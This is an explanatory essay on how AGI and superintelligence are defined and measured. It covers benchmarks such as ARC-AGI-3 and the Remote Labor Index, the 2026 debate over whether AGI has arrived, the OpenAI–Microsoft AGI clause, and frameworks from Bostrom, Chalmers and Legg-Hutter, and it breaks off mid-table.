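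The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. DeepMind's own Levels of AGI sets a higher standard, comparing a system with adults who already have the skill. A system that writes computer programs better than 70 percent of high-school graduates might still be worse than almost every programmer.

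However, the framework requires this performance in every faculty at once, which few people could manage. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (one half to the tenth power). But human abilities tend to go together, and with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, the figure would be one in eleven. Either way, a system with this profile would be more evenly capable than the great majority of people in the sample.

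Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a model together with its tools rather than alone, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together anyway. But if the system can search the internet, a test of how well it remembers history becomes a test of how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

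The framework is still a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition), so nobody could yet fill in a reliable profile for a current model. They fairly criticize earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues define their baseline by describing a well-educated adult, whereas the DeepMind team would test a sample of such adults.

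### Learning efficiently: ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks most tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill alone is weak evidence of it. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess in a week and another takes ten years, they are equally skilled, but the first is a much better learner. Developers can often make a machine skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, so a fair test needs tasks the machine hasn't practised.

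Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts this into practice, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it as a series of benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions of the benchmark are made up of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

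ARC Prize often says that people can solve all of these tasks, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept a puzzle if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and about nine or ten people tried each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of the first version in which crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99 percent of the puzzles were each solved by at least one worker. A model that scored 80 percent on that set would therefore have beaten the average worker but missed some puzzles that people could solve.

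*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Commercial models improved at about the same rate. The best one ARC Prize had verified in December 2025 scored 37.6 percent, and by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that testers score each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 percent for that level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1 percent. The AI gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the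 person, and later levels count for more.

At the launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize uses a less demanding baseline, the median number of actions among people who finished the level. It had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

The squaring makes the percentages hard to interpret. An agent that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent, despite being nearly as efficient as a good human player. An agent that matched the baseline on levels worth 63 percent of the marks and never finished the others would get the same score.

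In March the best model scored 0.37 percent. Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness. This is the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
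|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7 percent in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

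Which column to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should solve the games that way. But a human player doesn't forget the reasoning behind each move and start again from a page of notes, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost. He rightly rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, since Claude Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, then 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

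GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC Prize's own measure of efficiency, it learns these games faster than people do, but that measure counts only moves in the game, and the model can reason for any length of time between them. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's run cost $19,000, which is about $140 per game if it covered all 135 games and more if it covered fewer.

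The other doubt is that the models may have practised on similar games. Chollet's measure only works if the games are new to the player, and by mid-2026 developers had seen the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but they don't show what training data Anthropic used.

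Chollet said in the spring that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*), and that rise came within months. ARC Prize calls it a major milestone but still doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. That seems right, since the results are strong evidence against the view that AI models can only repeat what they have memorised, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could learn to run a hospital ward. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas.

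### Paid freelance work

A good profile on cognitive tests doesn't guarantee that a system is useful, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on real work as well. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

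In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded at 41.3 percent of projects at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. Thirteen months earlier, the best agent had failed nearly every project.

The human baseline here is a working professional, which is much more demanding than a random high-school graduate. But if a second freelancer redid every project, some results would probably be worse than the originals, so the typical human score could be well below 100 percent.

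Each project either passes or fails, so a score of 41.3 percent means that the agent passed 41.3 percent of the projects, not that its work is 41.3 percent as good as a professional's. Some failed projects may need only an hour of corrections, while others may be useless. The score can also differ a lot from the share of the money the agent would earn. If an agent passed 40 projects worth $100 each and failed 60 worth $1,000 each, it would score 40 percent but earn only $4,000 of the available $64,000, or about 6 percent.

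Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition, pointing out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. An agent with no lasting memory could still do well on the index if each project came with all the files it needed. The same lack of memory would be a much bigger problem for a regular employee, who has to remember what the client disliked last spring.

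### What an average hides

People who are very good at mathematics can usually also play a simple game without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, but scored only 7.8 percent in the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of such games. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by this. The harness was part of the explanation, so some jaggedness comes from how people test a model and some from the model itself.

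Raw scores are a poor guide to which abilities are strong and which are weak. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Most people would get close to zero on the mathematics, and many could do a good deal of the computer work, so compared with people, Astra's abilities are far more uneven than the 25-point gap suggests.

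The AGI Score hides the high points of such a profile because it caps each domain at ten points. GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics in 2025, so a model that settles a famous conjecture can't score any higher in that domain.

An average also hides low scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so forget everything it learns. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Producing a single number requires a rule for combining the domain scores, and the choice of rule can change which system comes first. The table below applies three rules to GPT-4, GPT-5 and an invented "even" system that scores 35 percent in every domain.

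| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | 35% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% | 35% |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 0% | 35% |

With equal weights, GPT-5 ranks first, the even system second and GPT-4 last. Giving more weight to the three most school-like subjects raises GPT-5's score by 17 points and moves GPT-4 ahead of the even system. The weakest-domain rule puts the even system first and ties GPT-4 with GPT-5, since neither could store memories.

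The weakest-domain rule makes sense because some abilities can't replace others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its worst part. A person with severe amnesia could not hold most jobs, even if they were excellent at calculus. The rule is about right for a task that needs all ten abilities.

Most tasks don't need all ten abilities, however. The rule is also weak because its result depends on how finely the testers divide the abilities. If they dropped memory storage, GPT-5's weakest domain would be speed, at 30 percent. If they then split memory retrieval into its two parts, GPT-5 would be back at zero, because it got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. With fine enough divisions, almost any person would also have a zero somewhere.

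*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compromises by combining averaging rules that range from lenient ones, which let strengths make up for weaknesses, to strict ones, which hardly do. This lowers GPT-5's score to about 24 percent. The figure reflects the gaps in the model's profile, but it depends just as much on the original ten domains, and an employer would learn more from the ten separate scores.

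### Where the strongest public systems stand

| Measure | Human comparison | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | GPT-5: 57% (October 2025) |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | No results for real systems |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles that at least two people solved | Best competition entry: 91.25%; Claude Opus 5: 90.4% |
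| ARC-AGI-3 | First-time players from the general public | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% in the standard harness; GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with an adapter |
| Remote Labor Index | Professional freelancers | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

The best public systems of late 2026 learn unfamiliar puzzles and small games about as efficiently as people, or more efficiently if they are allowed to keep their reasoning between moves. They match professionals on roughly two in five freelance projects. They have no current score on the two measures meant to cover all of human cognition.

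## Has AGI arrived, and who decides?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters he thought AGI had arrived. In October, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said it was two or three years away. Both had access to much the same public test results, so they probably disagree at least partly about what AGI means.

### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in Nature in February 2026 that current large language models are already AGI. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, applies to machines the standard that people apply to each other. An account by Johnson for the University of California San Diego, together with the passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, gives roughly these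 steps:

1. A generally intelligent system performs well in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. No exact threshold exists, but clear cases show how much is enough.
2. Individual people are clear cases of general intelligence.
3. AGI therefore can't require more than an individual person has. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike brain or superintelligence.
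4. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines the same way.
5. The best language models behave well enough to qualify.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the last step into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In March 2025, another group at the university found that judges choosing between the language model GPT-4.5 and a person took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think models meet the lower two tiers,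 and that the top one can't be necessary because hardly anyone meets it.

The argument is good at exposing double standards. Critics complain that language models make things up, but people have false memories and still count as intelligent. Critics also say a mind needs a body, and Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They compare a model that acts only when asked with the Oracle of Delphi, which also only answered questions.

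These replies are more convincing individually than together. Hawking could hardly move, but he chose his own research questions and remembered what he had found. A person with severe amnesia can still want things and reason about how to get them. No person has all the gaps of a language model at once, so we can't conclude from these cases that a system with all those gaps is generally intelligent.

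In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then call it anthropocentric to count tasks that need a body. Another philosopher, Will Conner, objected there that people might well call a brain in a vat intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent.

### Whether behaviour is enough

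Other critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this inference to functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so Salvaggio considers it circular to treat that text as evidence of thought. Salvaggio would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

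The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point at Daily Nous, using fruit as an example. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Maudlin thinks that how a machine came about is ordinary evidence, so considering it is not a bias.

Engineers know that training adjusts language models statistically to predict the next piece of text. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that this mechanism explains what the models do without any need to mention intelligence, whereas nobody has a comparable explanation of human behaviour.

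That explanation seems too coarse, because prediction alone can't explain the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both predict text, but GPT-4 got four out of ten for mathematics on the AGI Score and GPT-5 got full marks. Bergen says that researchers have built very capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

Salvaggio's objection is stronger, but it applies to some tasks more than others. Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of a mathematical proof. It is much less true of comforting a lonely person, because the words may look right without helping. The objection therefore weakens Chen and colleagues' conversational tier more than the olympiad results in their expert tier.

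Their best reply is that AGI depends on what a system can do, as most definitions in use assume, so they don't need to prove anything about what happens inside it. The critics can answer that the public understands the term differently. Salvaggio worries that people who hear "AGI" will assume the system knows what it is talking about and trust it with decisions that need judgment.

Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance only makes the imitation more convincing. If so, no test result could count in favour of AGI, and progress since February would make no difference.

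### Which abilities are missing

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues make their case only by redefining AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. The three argue that language models fall short of that standard because the models have no persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes.

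They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to stay confident. Comparing only the ratings would miss this difference, which would matter a great deal to an editor who relied on the model for a difficult story.

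Some of their other evidence has quickly become dated. They played down AI proofs of open problems, partly because some of those problems had gone unsolved because they were obscure rather than difficult. That is harder to say of the cycle double cover conjecture, which GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved. Their criticism of AI's performance on long tasks is also weaker now that OpenAI's systems carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

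Other gaps remain. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the problems Hassabis named in April 2026: learning continuously from experience, keeping track of information over long periods, and reasoning consistently. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell asks why a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another.

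Chen and colleagues can reply that people with poor memories are still intelligent, and that an oracle needs no goals. Conner thinks the oracle comparison assumes what it should prove, since forming new goals in a new situation is plausibly part of general intelligence. The memory objection seems stronger than the one about goals, because a system that can't learn from last month's work will fail at many ordinary jobs, even though a system without its own goals can still do any task someone gives it.

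Two papers from the second half of 2026 reject the evidence more generally. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test all of them. That is a fair warning, but a system might still meet the untested requirements. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately model. This holds only if matching people's abilities requires such a model. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person, and its developers didn't need a mathematical model of how people play.

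### Whether the question has an answer

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects mainly to the question of whether AGI has arrived. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but reply that people can recognise clear cases without one. A person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, just as some men are clearly bald even though no particular number of hairs marks the boundary.

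But clear cases help only with things that resemble them. A man with slightly less hair than a bald man is obviously bald too, but a language model that can prove theorems and can't remember yesterday isn't slightly less than a person or slightly more than a calculator. The vagueness objection is therefore right about the word "AGI", though some narrower questions still have answers, such as whether a model can do a particular accountant's job for a year.

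### Claims and denials since the summer

OpenAI's leaders have taken different positions on AGI. Days before the company released Astra on September 3, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly complained that AGI was badly defined and at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). At the launch briefing, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

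Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Brockman gave a personal opinion and left users to decide, a position much harder to refute than a company's claim that its model passes a specified test.

OpenAI's charter still sets a test for AGI, which must be highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company published many scores for Astra but none on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The missing score proves nothing by itself, but Astra matched professionals on only about 21 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is well short of "most", at least for freelance work.

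Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Astra AGI but had also said that AGI arrived in March. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more cautious and wrote that AI could only simulate aspects of human behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists also disputed Brockman's claim.

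Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away in December 2025, but by October 2026 expected it in 2028 or 2029. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

### One system, opposite verdicts

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, and checks whether each would support the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and the last column below adds later results for GPT-6 Astra.

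| What the definition counts | Verdict on 2024–2025 evidence | Later evidence from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | Strong results on more tasks |
| Economic value of the work it can replace | Undecided | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Position on a capability scale | Not yet; "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels | No new rating |
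| Psychometric profile | Not AGI; GPT-5 scored 57% | No published score |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | Not AGI; the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |

People can agree about every answer GPT-5 gives and still disagree about whether it is AGI. On the AGI Score, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. It can be called AGI if the standard is matching a well-educated adult on many tasks, but not if the standard is matching that adult across the whole range.

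The results for skill acquisition have changed the most. If AGI were defined only by the ARC-AGI-3 score, Astra could have qualified in one harness but not in the other.

Aguilera Briones also rates each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can turn it into an agreed test, whether it requires breadth, whether it makes clear if autonomy is necessary, whether it specifies the comparison group, and whether its meaning is stable over time. The performance definition rated partial on one criterion and low on the other four. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did best, each rating high on three criteria and partial on two. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules.

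Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says nobody has tested whether other evaluators would reach the same ratings. The low marks for the performance definition are particularly weak evidence, because Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from common arguments without specifying the tasks or the comparison group, then marked it down for those omissions. Chen and colleagues' version is more specific, although it also has no pass mark. The opposite verdicts are more reliable than the ratings, since anyone can check them against the published scores.

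### Choosing the definition

Feser gives the example of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that the yellow metal he has dug up must be gold. It may be gold, but pyrite would pass the same test.

A developer could do something similar with AGI. Suppose a model beats university graduates on 30 of 50 tasks. The developer could define AGI as beating graduates on most tasks, or drop the 20 failures and report that the model beats graduates on every remaining task. No individual score would be false. But a customer who hears "AGI" will probably expect, wrongly, that the model can do the other 20 tasks too, even though the developer never explicitly said so. Choosing the tasks and the pass mark before anyone sees the results would partly prevent this.

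Aguilera Briones observes that announcing AGI can help a company raising capital, while delaying the announcement can help one trying to avoid regulation, and the same company may do both for different audiences. Nvidia also benefits if customers believe its chips produce AGI. These interests are a good reason to ask who chose the definition of AGI and when, though they don't make a claim false.

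### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to change once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

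The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This would be a poor test of intelligence, because a very profitable advertising system could pass it without being able to do much else, and a real AGI could fail it if competitors sold something similar at low prices. But it protected the investors, since OpenAI couldn't end their rights by announcing AGI before it had systems that could generate those profits.

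In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so neither company could decide the matter alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models. But Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to want an early declaration and Microsoft a reason to want a late one.

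That arrangement lasted about six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The published terms don't mention the panel, but Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

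Tech Trenches points out that Brockman's announcement came 129 days after the new terms. Those terms made the claim easier to make. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel of experts, and Microsoft would have had a reason to dispute it, with billions of dollars at stake. But the timing doesn't show that the change led to the announcement, and Astra was a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had in April.

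### Who can check an unreleased model

Outsiders can test a released model and publish what they find, as ARC Prize did with Astra's two scores. For an unreleased model, they mostly depend on what the company chooses to show them.

The US government examined Astra before its release, and Brockman told reporters that it hadn't asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers may give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release, but they don't have to, and they don't need the agencies' approval to release a model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers using a classified benchmarking process, so the public can't see how they are chosen.

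Thirty days is also a short time for testing some of the disputed abilities. Testers could measure a system's skill at mathematics or hacking in that time, but could hardly find out whether it learns from a year of experience.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models if a developer's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alarm. It can demand access to a model through an API, or to its source code. According to The Next Web, these powers apply only once a model is on the market, so the Commission couldn't use them to check a claim about an unreleased model.

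Private testers may be excellent, but the developer chooses them. Axios reported that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak programme and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. If a company said it had an AGI too dangerous to release, most outsiders could not tell whether this was true.

### Definitions in law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term AGI. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This standard is much lower than AGI, and ordinary chatbots are built on models that meet it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Computation is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is only an indirect guide to ability because better methods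 can produce a stronger model with less computation.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence". The definition roughly requires a system to operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The performance condition is close to the usual definition of AGI, so a system could qualify as a superintelligence under the bill without being better than people at most tasks.

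## How is intelligence above the human level graded?

Once a system is better than everyone, comparing it with individual people doesn't show how much better it is. Level 5 of DeepMind's Levels of AGI, for example, covers both a system that narrowly beats the best person at each task and one that could outthink all universities combined. To grade such systems, researchers have to compare them with large groups of people or find a measure that doesn't depend on people.

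### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a decade of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of this. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

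A single achievement usually can't show which form of intelligence produced it. Suppose an AI system proves a hard theorem in a day. It may have reasoned like an ordinary mathematician for the equivalent of thirty years, run 10,000 copies that each tried a different approach, or had an idea that no human mathematician would have had.

An investigator could vary speed and the number of copies separately. If the system still finds the proof when slowed to human speed, but takes thirty years, speed made the difference. If one copy fails in the time the 10,000 took, the number of copies mattered. Quality is the hardest to establish, because it means no number of people would have succeeded in any amount of time. Nobody can test that, so a claim of quality superintelligence would probably rest on ruling out speed and the number of copies.

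Some evidence suggests that the best systems of 2026 are not mainly collective intelligences. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites an interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what one agent can do over a long stretch of work. It also cites experiments in which adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks with steps that depend on each other. This evidence doesn't separate speed from quality, since a long stretch of work for an agent may take only a few hours.

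Chalmers's 2010 paper grades systems by how intelligent they are, regardless of what makes them intelligent. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is superintelligence. Chalmers uses these grades as steps in the argument for an intelligence explosion. People who can build AI will probably be able to improve it into AI+, which can then take over the design work.

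The two schemes can classify the same system differently. A mind exactly like an average person's, running 10,000 times faster, would be a speed superintelligence under Bostrom's scheme but might only be AI under Chalmers's. Chalmers's grades are also very wide. AI+ includes both a system 1 percent more intelligent than the best human and one just short of superintelligence. Chalmers defines superintelligence using the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse, but nobody has a unit for measuring that gap.

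### Ten thousand experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a more concrete standard. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must do so on virtually all tasks that people care about, and about ten times faster. If the group has 20,000 members, the system has to surpass 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

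On some tasks a crowd does worse than one good person. Twenty thousand people voting on chess moves would probably lose to the world champion. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the system with the best that people could achieve, alone or in a group of the ideal size. A system that matched experts at everything but didn't surpass them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

The standard limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the experts could use whatever technology existed at the time, the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, they could spend the first few years building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever be far ahead of them. Ten years with 2010 technology isn't enough to build one, so the experts have to solve the problem themselves.

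But a fixed date also makes the standard less relevant over time. A team of experts with the AI tools of 2026 might beat the 2010 group at many tasks. A system could therefore meet this definition of superintelligence while being only slightly better than the people of its own time, if they had good enough tools.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition they call "human obsolescence". A system would be a superintelligence if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. A weak system would fail this test, because the people could raise the score by doing most of the work themselves.

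They rejected this definition partly because it could set the bar much higher. People working with a very strong AI might keep adding something useful long after the AI had surpassed any group of unaided experts. The name is also misleading, because even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

The rejected definition has the practical advantage that testers could apply it, whereas the accepted one would require 20,000 experts with no knowledge of anything since 2010. Testers could give a system a set of problems, then give it similar problems with a hundred experts to help, and compare the scores. If the score improved, the system had not reached the bar. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence that the system had, since the experts might not have found the best way to help.

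Past research is only a rough substitute for that group. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Experts had failed to prove it for more than a decade, but there were not tens of thousands of them, and most also had other work. Even a clear win on this problem would cover only one task, whereas the definition covers virtually all tasks.

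### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and don't give an exact threshold for AGI or superintelligence. They base the continuum on a measure that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Both also co-wrote the DeepMind report.

The measure treats every task as an environment. An agent takes actions in it, observes what happens and receives rewards, which are scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments that a computer could simulate, of

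2^(−K) × the agent's expected reward in that environment.

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, while a million random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits can reproduce them. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

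The table below compares two invented agents in just two environments.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
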